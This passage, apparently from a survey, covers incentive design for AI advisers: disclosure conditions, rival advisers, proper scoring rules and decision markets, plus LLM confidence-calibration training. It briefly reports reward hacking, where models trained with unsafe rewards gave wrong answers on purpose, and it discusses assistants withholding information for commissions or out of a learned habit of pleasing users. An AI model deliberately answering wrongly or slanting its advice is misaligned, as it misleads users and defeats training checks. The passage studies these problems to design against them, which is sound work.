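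For this kind of production, Catonini and Stepanov find that full disclosure is optimal if both coefficients are below 1 and the agent's is at least as high as the principal's. It is also optimal if both are above 1 and the principal's is at least as high as the agent's. In that second case, disclosure lowers average effort, but it is still optimal because the principal cares most about output when productivity is low. Full disclosure is not optimal if the coefficients lie on opposite sides of 1. Their results do not settle the remaining cases.

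### Simpler and more exact tests

Passing this test guarantees that full disclosure is optimal, but an assistant can fail it and still disclose everything. Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, and later Kolotilin and colleagues gave an exact criterion for a narrower class of problems. Full disclosure is optimal if and only if the assistant never gains by concealing which of two states holds, whatever their relative probabilities. *Persuasion and Matching* (2023) states this as an inequality to check for every pair of states and every weighting. It assumes that higher states always call for higher actions, an assumption Catonini and Stepanov do not need. Kolotilin and colleagues also offer an easier test for when the person's best action equals the state she expects. To pass, the assistant's utility must be convex in the action, and its marginal utility from the action must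 not fall as the state rises.

These tests give very different results for an assistant that thinks the person overreacts. Suppose her best action equals the state, the assistant prefers β times the state, and both have squared-error losses. Merging states into one message changes the assistant's expected payoff by (1 - 2β) times the variance of the state within that message. By the exact criterion, full disclosure is therefore optimal whenever β is at least one half. An assistant that wants her to respond 60% as strongly as she does will tell her everything, while one that wants 40% will tell her nothing. Catonini and Stepanov's condition confirms that full disclosure is optimal only for β of 1 or more, and the easier test never confirms it, because the assistant's payoff is concave in her action.

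Mensch (2021), in *Monotone persuasion*, studies whether a higher state makes a higher action more attractive to both parties. Mensch's condition for full disclosure uses a "virtual utility", which adjusts the sender's utility to account for the receiver having to be willing to take the action. Catonini and Stepanov find this condition insightful but hard to apply.

### When someone else still has to report

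All of these tests assume that the person decides as soon as she hears the assistant. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026) studies a manager who must first hear from someone else. A firm has assessed an employee's potential and decides how much of the assessment to announce to the employee and the manager. The employee then describes the project, without proof, and the manager decides how ambitious an assignment to give. Both think higher potential justifies a harder assignment, but the employee gives potential more weight. A good assessment therefore widens their disagreement and makes the employee's account of the project less credible.

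The firm may want to withhold the assessment even if it shares the manager's goals exactly. In one of Kishishita and Tsujita's examples, potential is either 0.025 or 0.1, and the employee gives it 11/3 times the manager's weight. The employee can credibly send three different messages about the project if both learn that potential is low, but can convey nothing if they learn that it is high. When high potential has a probability of 0.4, the firm's best policy is to say nothing, which gives the manager an average squared error of 0.0437, compared with 0.0460 if the firm announces everything.

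Full disclosure is optimal when the conflict between employee and manager is small enough, because the employee's reports stay informative. It is also optimal when the conflict is so large that the manager would learn nothing from the employee anyway. A larger conflict therefore does not always make the firm more secretive.

### Checkable evidence and a sceptical reader

An assistant at the far end of the scale gives the person's outcome no weight. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, the person guesses a string of yes-or-no facts, and the assistant wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. Under the assistant's best policy, her expected score is at most one and a half times what she would get unaided. If the facts are independent, she gains nothing, because the assistant can blur each one separately, as it does under a pure commission. If they are correlated, advice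 about one fact can reveal something about another, and in an example with six facts she gains about 26%.

Checkable evidence can reveal much more if the buyer reads silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how a seller's self-interest can make that reading correct. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and a buyer orders an amount equal to the quality she expects. The seller wants a large order and can prove the quality or stay silent. If the buyer expected an average product after silence, she would order 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their proof. Silence would then mean a quality of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so the seller with a 3 would show proof too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so the seller with a 2 does the same. Only the seller with a 1 has no reason to show proof, and the buyer can infer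 that quality from silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

Unravelling starts only if someone gains by revealing everything. *From Design to Disclosure* applies the same kind of evidence to a shopper who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. If she proves her exact value, the monopolist charges that amount and she gains nothing, so unravelling never starts. The game has an equilibrium close to any division of the gains from trade that leaves the shopper no worse off and earns the monopolist at least as much as charging everyone a single price.

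As the previous section showed, unravelling also fails when the buyer is unsure what evidence the seller holds, and she often has reason to be unsure. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a count of 4,209 clinical trials that had to report results to the US drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, of which only about 41% did so within the required one year. In the paper's model, the sender runs one public test and can then run more in private and show only the results it likes.

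In one of their examples, a buyer can take nothing, a basic plan or a full plan, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the seller. She takes the basic plan if the probability that the product is good is at least one third, and the full plan if it is at least two thirds. Suppose the public test leaves her thinking the probability is one half. The seller would like to run a decisive private test and show her the result only if the product is good. If she expects this, she treats the absence of a decisive result as bad news. If she is unsure enough about how many tests the seller can run, the seller may be unable to earn as much as it would by committing to reveal everything it finds. If she knows the number, the seller can prove it is hiding nothing by showing her that many results, including worthless ones.

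But the buyer's suspicion may not help her when the seller earns a pure commission. Once she has decided to buy, the seller gains nothing from a further test. The recommendation policy that gives her no benefit therefore remains an equilibrium, however many hidden tests she imagines. If the number of possible tests has no upper limit, Dai and colleagues also find an equilibrium in which the seller discloses everything, because the buyer treats anything short of proof as a sign that the seller is hiding the worst state still possible. The theory does not determine which equilibrium people would reach.

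Arieli and Stewart's result is better for the seller, partly because their main theorem lets the buyer respond to unexpected evidence with any belief, even one that contradicts conclusive proof. Dai and colleagues require her to accept such proof, which seems the more natural assumption for evidence she can check.

### Rival advisers

A second adviser can make disclosure depend less on the buyer's suspicion. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) let several senders choose any tests they like, including tests that depend on each other's results. Each sender can add to what the person learns but cannot take away what the others have told her. No outcome is stable if any sender would prefer a more informative one.

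Suppose in the two-state product example one adviser earns a commission if the person buys and another earns the same if she does not. Under the first adviser's commission-maximizing policy, she buys 60% of the time. The second adviser can cut that to 30% by revealing which recommended products are unsuitable. If she is refusing products that might suit her, the first adviser gains by revealing those that do. The only stable outcome is full disclosure. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains why exactly opposed interests lead to this outcome. Either adviser can always reveal the state, so neither can end up with less than it would get under full disclosure. Since one's gain is the other's loss, neither can end up with more.

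The effect of competition on disclosure depends on which tests the senders have. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can raise or lower the amount of information when some tests are unavailable. The number of senders also matters when each discloses only the quality of its own offer. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), senders reveal more as more rivals join, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders. In the laboratory experiment of *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), adding a second sender increased the total information and the receiver's earnings, but the senders fell short of the full disclosure that theory predicts.

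The biases of competing assistants can cancel out even if no two are exact opposites. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who consults several AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model gains as much as the doctor does from good treatment, but also gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If every drug on the list has a sponsor and the bonuses are equal, the bonuses add up to the same total whatever the doctor prescribes, so the average of the models' utilities is the doctor's utility plus a constant.

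To see why this is enough, suppose the models are in equilibrium and one of them switched to telling the doctor everything. The doctor would then choose the best treatment, whichever model had switched. Since no model gains by switching, each must already do at least as well as it would if the doctor chose the best treatment. If some weighted average of the models' utilities equals the doctor's, the doctor must also do at least that well. If the average matches the doctor's utility only to within ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

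Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the person, and under up to 100 rewordings of it, representing rival assistants. The best weighted mix of rewordings came substantially closer to the original than the best single rewording did. This is an easy test because rewordings of one prompt are likely to scatter around it, but the mix also did better in a comparison with human answers to opinion surveys.

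Averaging the advisers' utilities does not remove a bias they all share. If the doctor's best choice is sometimes to prescribe nothing, and no sponsor pays for that, every average of the models' utilities still favours prescribing. The same problem arises with two brokers who both earn sales commissions. Full disclosure is an equilibrium for them, because once one has told the client everything, the other cannot undo it. But the policy that leaves the client with nothing is also an equilibrium, and both brokers earn more from it.

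## Paying for accurate forecasts with scoring rules

A developer can also reward the assistant for accurate forecasts, regardless of what the person decides. Meteorologists have long judged weather forecasts this way. A *scoring rule* sets the reward based only on the forecast and what then happens. The theory is simplest for events that the forecast cannot influence, such as tomorrow's rain.

### Rules that make honesty pay

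Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is *p* and reports *r*. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule *proper* if reporting *r* = *p* maximizes the forecaster's expected score, and *strictly proper* if it is the only report that does.

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. For example, one rule pays a forecaster who reports a probability *r* of rain *r* if it rains and 1 - *r* if it stays dry. If he believes the chance of rain is 0.4, he expects to earn 0.4*r* + 0.6(1 - *r*) = 0.6 - 0.2*r*, so his best report is zero.

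The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, pays -(*r* - *x*)², where *x* is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The expected score is

-*p*(1 - *p*) - (*r* - *p*)²,

and the forecaster's report affects only the last term, which is zero when he is honest. With a belief of 0.4, honesty earns -0.24 on average and a report of 0.5 earns -0.25, so the lie costs 0.01. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles these figures.)

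The logarithmic rule pays ln *r* if it rains and ln(1 - *r*) if it does not. It is also strictly proper, and the same lie lowers the expected payment by about 0.02. The two rules differ most for extreme forecasts. If it rains, a forecaster who reported no chance of rain loses 1 under the quadratic rule and an infinite amount under the logarithmic rule.

A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. For example, a rule could pay 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. This gives him no reason to lie, but it pays the same for a report of 0.6 as for one of 0.9.

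### The convex curve behind every proper rule

Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief *p*. Every proper rule comes from a convex *G*, and apart from some technicalities at certainty, every convex *G* gives a proper rule:

score if it rains = *G*(*p*) + (1 - *p*)*G′*(*p*),

score if it stays dry = *G*(*p*) - *p* *G′*(*p*),

where *G′* is the slope of the curve. The rule is strictly proper if *G* is strictly convex, meaning that it has no straight stretches. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result from John McCarthy's 1956 version, for a finite number of outcomes, to a general one by Gneiting and Raftery. Leonard Savage's paper of 1971 made it part of the theory of subjective probability.

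For the quadratic rule, *G*(*p*) = *p*² - *p*. At 0.4 its height is -0.24 and its slope is -0.2, so the formulas give -0.36 for rain and -0.16 for a dry day, which equal -(0.6)² and -(0.4)². Each report corresponds to a tangent to the curve, and the forecaster's expected score is the height of that tangent at his true belief. The tangent at 0.5 is flat, at a height of -0.25. At 0.4 it lies 0.01 below the curve, so a forecaster who believes 0.4 but reports 0.5 lowers his expected score by 0.01. Since a convex curve never dips below its tangents, no false report can raise his expected score.

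The same curve determines what he would lose by garbling his forecast. Suppose he has a satellite image that moves his belief from 0.4 to either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal probability. On average, he earns -0.15 if he reports his updated belief and -0.24 if he reports 0.4 in both cases. A strictly proper score therefore gives him a reason to put everything he knows about the event into his forecast, but no reason to show anyone the image.

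### Scores that come from decisions

Someone who acts on a forecast creates a scoring rule, even without meaning to. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must hold a civic ceremony either in the park or in a rented banquet hall. If the park is worth 1 to her in dry weather and 0 in rain, and the hall is worth 0.5 in any weather, she rents the hall when the reported probability of rain is at least 0.5.

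If the forecaster's pay equals her realized utility, an honest report maximizes his expected pay. If his belief is 0.4, any report below 0.5 sends her to the park and earns him 0.6 on average, while any higher report earns him 0.5. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) builds a scoring rule this way from any decision problem. The rule scores a forecast by the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were right.

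The mayor's rule is proper but not strictly proper. Reports of 0.1 and 0.4 both send her to the park, so they earn the same score. Her *G* consists of two straight lines that meet at 0.5, the same curve that described an aligned assistant's value earlier. Dawid notes that a rule of this kind is strictly proper only if different beliefs always call for different actions.

Serving many people can have the same effect. Let each person take a precaution if the forecast is at least her own threshold *t*. A needless precaution costs her *t*, and an unprotected soaking costs her 1 - *t*. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is

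∫ (1 - *t*) d*t*, taken from *r* to 1, or (1 - *r*)²/2 if it rains, and

∫ *t* d*t*, taken from 0 to *r*, or *r*²/2 if it does not.

That is half the quadratic score. Gneiting and Raftery describe Mark Schervish's general result that almost any proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mix of such decisions. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic rule gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. A developer who does not know what users will do with a forecast could reasonably treat a strictly proper score as a stand-in for the users' average utility.

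### A forecaster with a stake in the banquet hall

In Boutilier's example, the forecaster may be related to the owner of the hall and get a small kickback if the mayor rents it. If the kickback is 0.05 and his belief is 0.4, reporting 0.5 lowers his expected quadratic score by 0.01 but gets him the kickback, so he lies.

The mayor could multiply the score by some number *k*. The lie then costs 0.01*k*, and *k* = 5 is just enough to deter it. But at a belief of 0.49, the lie costs only 0.0001*k*, and deterring it takes *k* = 500. In general, lying is profitable whenever the belief is less than √(0.05/*k*) below the threshold. This distance is never zero, so no finite multiple deters every lie.

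The mayor could also pay him *k* times her realized utility. Both payments in the table vary by up to *k*.

| *k* | Lies pay under the quadratic score | Lies pay under a share of her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 0.28 to 0.5 | from 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 5 | from 0.40 to 0.5 | from 0.49 to 0.5 |
| 20 | from 0.45 to 0.5 | from 0.4975 to 0.5 |
| 500 | from 0.49 to 0.5 | from 0.4999 to 0.5 |

The share does better here because the mayor's loss from a false report is 0.5 - *p*, which shrinks in proportion to the distance from the threshold, while the quadratic penalty shrinks with the square of that distance. The penalty also applies to errors between 0.1 and 0.2, which would never change the mayor's decision. But the lies that still benefit the forecaster when *k* is large do little harm. With *k* = 500, the mayor never loses more than 0.01 by renting the hall when she should not have.

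Boutilier's remedy is for the mayor to pay a proper score and deduct 0.05, the size of the kickback, whenever she rents the hall. This cancels the kickback, so the forecaster is left with the score and has no reason to lie, whatever he believes. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal for such an adviser is a proper score minus whatever the adviser gains from the decision. Once the kickback is cancelled, even a very small strictly proper score is enough. The mayor also does not have to tell the forecaster her threshold, as long as he can check afterwards which venue she chose.

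The forecaster might still refuse to take part. If he thinks the mayor will rent the hall without his advice, he can stay silent and collect 0.05. To be sure of his help, she has to make sure he expects at least 0.05 in total, whatever he believes about the weather. Boutilier therefore recommends advisers whose interests are close to the decision-maker's, or whose stakes are small. Decision-makers often can't turn away everyone with a stake, because the people who know most about a new product, for instance, may work in the division that would build it.

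### When the adviser's interest is uncertain

The deduction has to equal the kickback exactly. Suppose the mayor deducts 0.05 but the kickback is 0.06. The forecaster still gains 0.01 from each rental, and under the plain quadratic score he lies when his belief is between 0.4 and 0.5. If the kickback is 0.04, he loses 0.01 from each rental and understates the risk of rain when his belief is between 0.5 and 0.6. In both cases the mayor loses at most 0.1. With no deduction, she could lose up to about 0.24 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

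Boutilier gives general bounds of this kind. If the decision-maker knows each of the adviser's possible gains to within a range of width δ, no lie can gain the adviser more than 2δ. The limit falls to δ if the decision-maker always deducts the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. If *G* is smooth and its curvature is at least *m*, the adviser will shade a forecast by a distance of at most √(4δ/*m*), or √(2δ/*m*) with the same-point deduction. Only lies that change the decision can hurt the decision-maker, so *G* should curve most around her thresholds, especially those where the wrong choice hurts her most.

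Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that the problem remains if the adviser's interest is private. In their example, a city consults experts about the risk of a hurricane before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to builders, and others own land the barriers would spoil. If the spending responds to the forecasts at all, no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the decision honest forecasts would have produced.

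They also work out how large the distortion must be. If the city spends ℓ times the average forecast of *n* experts, the worst-case distortion is roughly

(total outside interest / budget) × ℓ²/*n*.

A payment rule that concentrates incentives where the decision is most sensitive comes close to this limit. Bribery is easier to counter than an interest the experts already have, because the briber has to pay for every distortion. A large enough finite budget can make bribes unprofitable and restore the decision that honest reports would lead to.

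A developer who writes a commission into an assistant's reward knows its exact size and could deduct it, though leaving it out would be simpler. The bounds matter more for motives that nobody specified, such as a habit of pleasing users that a model learned from their ratings.

### Scoring what the reader comes to believe

Forecasters state a number, but assistants mostly write paragraphs. "Rain is possible" is true whether the chance of rain is 10% or 90%, so checking whether each sentence is true wouldn't distinguish the two cases. One way around this is to score the probabilities that a reader forms after reading the text.

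Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model on this objective in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. A reader sees a paragraph *z* from the model, later meets a question *x*, and assigns probabilities *f*(*x*, *z*) to the possible answers. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer. If a doctor reads a clinical note from the model and gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.6, the reward is ln 0.6, or about -0.51. If the note leads her to give it a probability of 0.05, the reward is about -3.

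Band and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. They took trivia questions and turned each into a request for a paragraph on its subject. They sampled many paragraphs for each request, and another model merged these into a summary that stated how confident to be in each claim, based on how often it appeared. After training on the summaries, Llama could write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward. Human readers would have been too slow for this step, so two other fine-tuned models took their place. One listed the answers that the paragraph suggested, and the other gave each a probability.

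For comparison, Band and colleagues trained the same model with a reward for stating the correct answer. They told the test readers to ignore their prior knowledge. The table gives the readers' accuracy and their expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident they were and how often they were right. For the biographies, the figures apply to individual claims.

| Task and reader | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for the reader's forecast |
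|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% accurate, error 0.40 | 60.1% accurate, error 0.12 |
| Trivia, simulated readers | 63.3%, 0.37 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| Science exam questions, simulated | 56.1%, 0.44 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions, simulated | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Biographies, claims checked by a model | 39.9%, 0.60 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

In the comparison columns, the calibration error is almost exactly the share of wrong answers, because the comparison model expressed no doubt and its readers were certain of nearly everything. Much of the improvement therefore comes from giving readers any stated confidence at all. The model trained only on the summaries already had an error of 0.16 with human readers. The scoring rule reduced it to 0.12, a much smaller gain than the table suggests.

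Band and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy in the biographies, which was already there before the reinforcement learning, to claims that were less precise and so easier to get right. Counting correct claims rewards this vagueness, but scoring the reader's forecasts does not, as long as someone asks her about the missing detail.

### Models that score their own answers

Later work mostly went back to having models state their confidence as a number, because models that reason before they answer had become overconfident. The usual training reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew. Adding a scoring rule for confidence is not an easy fix, because the model also chooses the answer and so can influence the event it is forecasting, which is whether that answer is correct.

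Under the quadratic score alone, a model whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right earns -0.24 on average. By giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, it earns a perfect 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding the score to the usual reward for correctness. If the answer has probability *p* of being right and the model says so, the expected total is

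*p* - *p*(1 - *p*) = *p*².

The expected total rises with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly. The logarithmic score does not work here. It makes the expected total negative whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, and deliberate nonsense scores higher in those cases.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The model had 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37 with the ordinary reward, and 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03 with the combined reward. On mathematics problems, accuracy was about 73% with both rewards, but the combined reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

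The results were weaker on subjects outside the training data. Averaged over six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 before any training. A separate model trained only to judge the answers had an error of 0.24, so most of this benefit was available without changing the reward, though it required running two models. The model trained with the new reward also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. The new reward mattered more than asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. On the training task, the reward without the reasoning step lowered the error from 0.37 to 0.09, while asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered it only to 0.34.

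Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards are safe, meaning that they don't encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. For example, multiplying the quadratic part of the reward by *k* is safe only up to *k* = 1. In their experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, while models trained with safe rewards resisted this.

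They also connect these rewards to a quiz in which a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 - *t*). Answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above *t*. Averaging such quizzes over many values of *t* gives a safe reward, and weighting each *t* by 2(1 - *t*) gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. As with the rain forecast, the score is a weighted average over people who need different degrees of certainty before they act.

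Other papers have varied the design. *SanSi* (2026) trains a decision model with a reward based on the quadratic score. This gave lower calibration error than ordinary supervised training in all three runs, averaging 0.076 against 0.093, while accuracy was slightly higher in one run and slightly lower in two. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach from a single answer to a distribution over several, which is closer to what a doctor with three possible diagnoses needs.

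### What a score cannot reach

A score measures accuracy only on the questions that somebody asks. Band and colleagues derived every request from the question that would later test the reader, so every response could be scored. Outside training, a person often asks for advice because she does not know which questions matter. For example, if an assistant is scored on its forecast of whether a drug will work, leaving out a side effect does not change its score.

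Drawing test questions at random helps only a little. Suppose a question about the side effect comes up after one paragraph in a thousand, and mentioning the side effect would raise the logarithmic score on that question by 2. Leaving it out then lowers the assistant's score by an average of 0.002 per paragraph. A slight training preference for short answers or a small commission on the drug could outweigh that.

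A perfect forecast can still leave out evidence the person needs. A mayor who has seen dark clouds from her window cannot tell whether a 40% forecast of rain already allows for them. She needs the forecaster's evidence to combine it with her own, but he earns nothing extra for sharing it.

Scoring a forecast also requires knowing the outcome. Nobody may ever find out whether an unsigned painting is by the artist named on the label, or what caused a fever that went away by itself. For such cases, economists have developed *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's reports. It relies on their information being correlated, and Wüthrich and colleagues know of no version that works when advisers have a stake in the decision.

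The mayor will see whether it rains no matter where she holds the ceremony. But people see many of the outcomes they want advice about only if they follow the advice. For example, a patient sees how well a treatment works for them only if they take it.

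## Paying for advice that decides what happens next

If an adviser is paid more for accurate forecasts, and those forecasts help a patient decide whether to take a treatment, the adviser can earn more by steering the patient towards the choice whose outcome is easiest to forecast.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example in which an adviser earns more by recommending a bad action than the best one. The best action leads to one of *m* equally likely outcomes, while the bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. The adviser recommends an action and forecasts its result. He is paid by a version of the quadratic score, which is twice the probability he gave to the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all his probabilities. If he recommends the best action and forecasts honestly, he earns 2/*m* - 1/*m* = 1/*m*, or 0.1 when there are ten possible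 outcomes. If he recommends the bad action, he can forecast its result with certainty and earns 1.

An adviser can still gain by lying when he forecasts every option and leaves the choice to the patient, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example, which is adapted here to medical treatments. Treatment A succeeds half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time, and the adviser earns the logarithmic score on his forecast for whichever one the patient takes. If he is honest, she takes A and he earns -0.69 on average. If he says that A succeeds only 20% of the time, she takes B and never discovers the lie, and his honest forecast for B earns him -0.56 on average.

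### Why only a share of the outcome works

Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payments avoid this. A *decision scoring rule* pays an adviser for recommending an action and forecasting its result. Once the advice is given, the payment depends only on the outcome of the action taken. The rule is proper if the adviser can do no better, on average, than to recommend the action that is best for the person being advised and forecast its result honestly.

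Suppose two treatments have the same expected utility for the patient, but one has a much more predictable result. If the adviser earned more for honest advice about the predictable one, they would recommend it even when it was slightly worse for the patient. A proper rule must therefore pay the same, on average, for any two honest recommendations with equal expected utility.

This also means the rule can't penalize a false account of the risks. Suppose she values no recovery at 0, partial recovery at 0.5 and full recovery at 1, and the recommended treatment leads to them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the adviser instead reports 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the expected utility is still 0.5, but the treatment sounds much safer.

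The adviser's false forecast is a mixture of one quarter of the truth and three quarters of a treatment that always brings partial recovery. Both parts and the mixture have an expected utility of 0.5, so honest advice about any of the three earns the same amount, say *K*. If the false forecast were correct, reporting it would earn *K*, which is a weighted average of what the report earns under the true probabilities and what it earns when partial recovery is certain. Neither amount can exceed *K*, because the adviser would then earn more by lying. Both must therefore equal *K*, so the adviser loses nothing by lying.

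The proof requires the false forecast to give some probability to every outcome that can really happen. A rule can fine an adviser if an outcome he called impossible occurs, but he can avoid the fine by giving it a one-in-a-million chance. When only two outcomes are possible, such as success and failure, the problem disappears because the expected utility determines both probabilities.

Similar reasoning fixes the form of the payment. Apart from some edge cases, it must be

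pay = *f* × *u* + *g*,

where *u* is her realized utility, *f* is never negative, and both *f* and *g* may depend on what the adviser reported. Suppose the payment were the square of her realized utility instead. A treatment that is certain to be worth 0.6 would earn the adviser 0.36, while an even gamble between 0 and 1 would earn him 0.5. He would recommend the gamble, although it is worth only 0.5 to her.

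The number *f* is the adviser's *outcome share*, the amount his pay rises for each unit of her realized utility. The simplest proper rule gives him a fixed share and requires no forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every other proper rule amounts to selling him shares at a schedule of rising prices.

### A price schedule with numbers

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, had already found one such rule. The adviser recommends an action and reports its expected utility *U*. He then receives

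2*Uu* - *U*².

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's terms, reporting *U* buys him 2*U* shares for a total price of *U*². At any point, the price per share for buying slightly more is half the number of shares he holds. He gains by buying until that price reaches what he expects a share to be worth, so the number he buys reveals the expected utility.

The table assumes that treatment A has an expected utility of 0.6 and treatment B one of 0.5.

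| Recommendation | Reported utility | Shares | Total price | Expected value of shares | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| A | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| A | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The adviser does best by recommending A and reporting 0.6. If he has no other interest in her choice, dividing every payment by a thousand would not change this, so the scheme can be cheap.

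The prices must be the same whatever he recommends. A discount of 0.12 on shares in treatment B, for example, would act like a commission on B, because honest advice about B would then earn him 0.37 and he would recommend it.

### What the adviser still has no reason to tell her

Full disclosure is optimal for an adviser with a share in the outcome, but a bare recommendation can serve him just as well. Oesterheld and Conitzer's result implies that no scoring rule can make full disclosure strictly better for him without sometimes making bad recommendations profitable. If she follows his advice, he has no strict reason to describe the spread of possible results or the chance of a particular side effect accurately. He also has no strict reason to be honest about the options he rejected, because his forecasts for them are never tested.

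This may matter less when she makes the decision herself, whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the person always does what the adviser recommends. In the earlier side-effect example, she decides, and an adviser who shares in her utility but doesn't know her tastes does strictly better by reporting the severity. But even an adviser with a share in the outcome gains nothing by mentioning a risk that could not change her mind, although she might want to prepare for it.

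Ordinary scoring rules can fill part of the gap. If she will see a test result before choosing, she can pay the adviser separately for forecasting it, because her choice cannot change the result. She can also use two advisers. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an expert who knows the best action earns a share of the outcome, and another expert earns a quadratic score for forecasting that outcome. The forecaster has no reason to mislead her because she always follows the first expert's recommendation. But this means she can use his forecast only to prepare for the outcome. If it could make her switch to another treatment, he would again have a reason to favour the more predictable one.

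### Decision markets and random choices

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* as a way to get forecasts for every option from many people at once. Traders bet on what would happen under each possible action. The decision-maker takes the action with the best forecast and cancels all bets on the others.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit this. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, cancels the bets on solar and pays her nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she earns 2/9 on average for correcting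 that forecast. Her lie lowers the company's chance of a profit from 2/5 to 1/3.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market gives traders a strict incentive for honesty only if every action has some chance of being taken. The decision-maker must also divide each score by the probability of the action taken. If she takes an option 1% of the time, a forecast about it is scored in about one decision in a hundred, but that score is multiplied by a hundred. On average, the trader earns the same as if she had tested every option. The paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. He gives more weight to questions he was less likely to pick, so students take every question equally seriously.

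Choosing actions at random does not by itself guarantee honest forecasts. Chen and Kash describe a rule under which a single adviser does strictly best by being honest when the decision-maker chooses between two actions with probabilities proportional to their forecast chances of success. But in a market that uses the same rule, a trader who agrees with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 earns more by changing both to 0.75. The decision-maker then can't tell which action is more likely to succeed, and the next trader who shares those beliefs has no reason to restore the original forecasts.

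Unlike outcome shares, the proper version gives her honest forecasts for every option, but she must sometimes take an action she believes is bad. A website testing two page layouts can easily accept that, but a patient can hardly promise to have the wrong operation one time in a hundred. Advisers who doubt her promise have no reason to be honest about the operation she would refuse. Payments also become erratic, because a forecaster who would normally lose at most 1 under the quadratic score can lose 100 on an option that had a 1% chance of being chosen.

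*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run such a decision market by trading securities. Traders' expected earnings are the same as under the matching scoring rule, but their actual earnings can differ. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adds an insurance scheme that transfers the organizer's risk to someone else.

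Chen and colleagues also study asking a single adviser only for a recommendation, which the decision-maker can then follow every time. This works exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the decision-maker's preferences. Anyone who maximizes expected utility meets this condition. A parent does not meet it if she would rather toss a coin for a single ticket than choose which of two children gets it, because a convex function never gives a random mixture a higher value than both of its parts.

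### Two forecasters in competition

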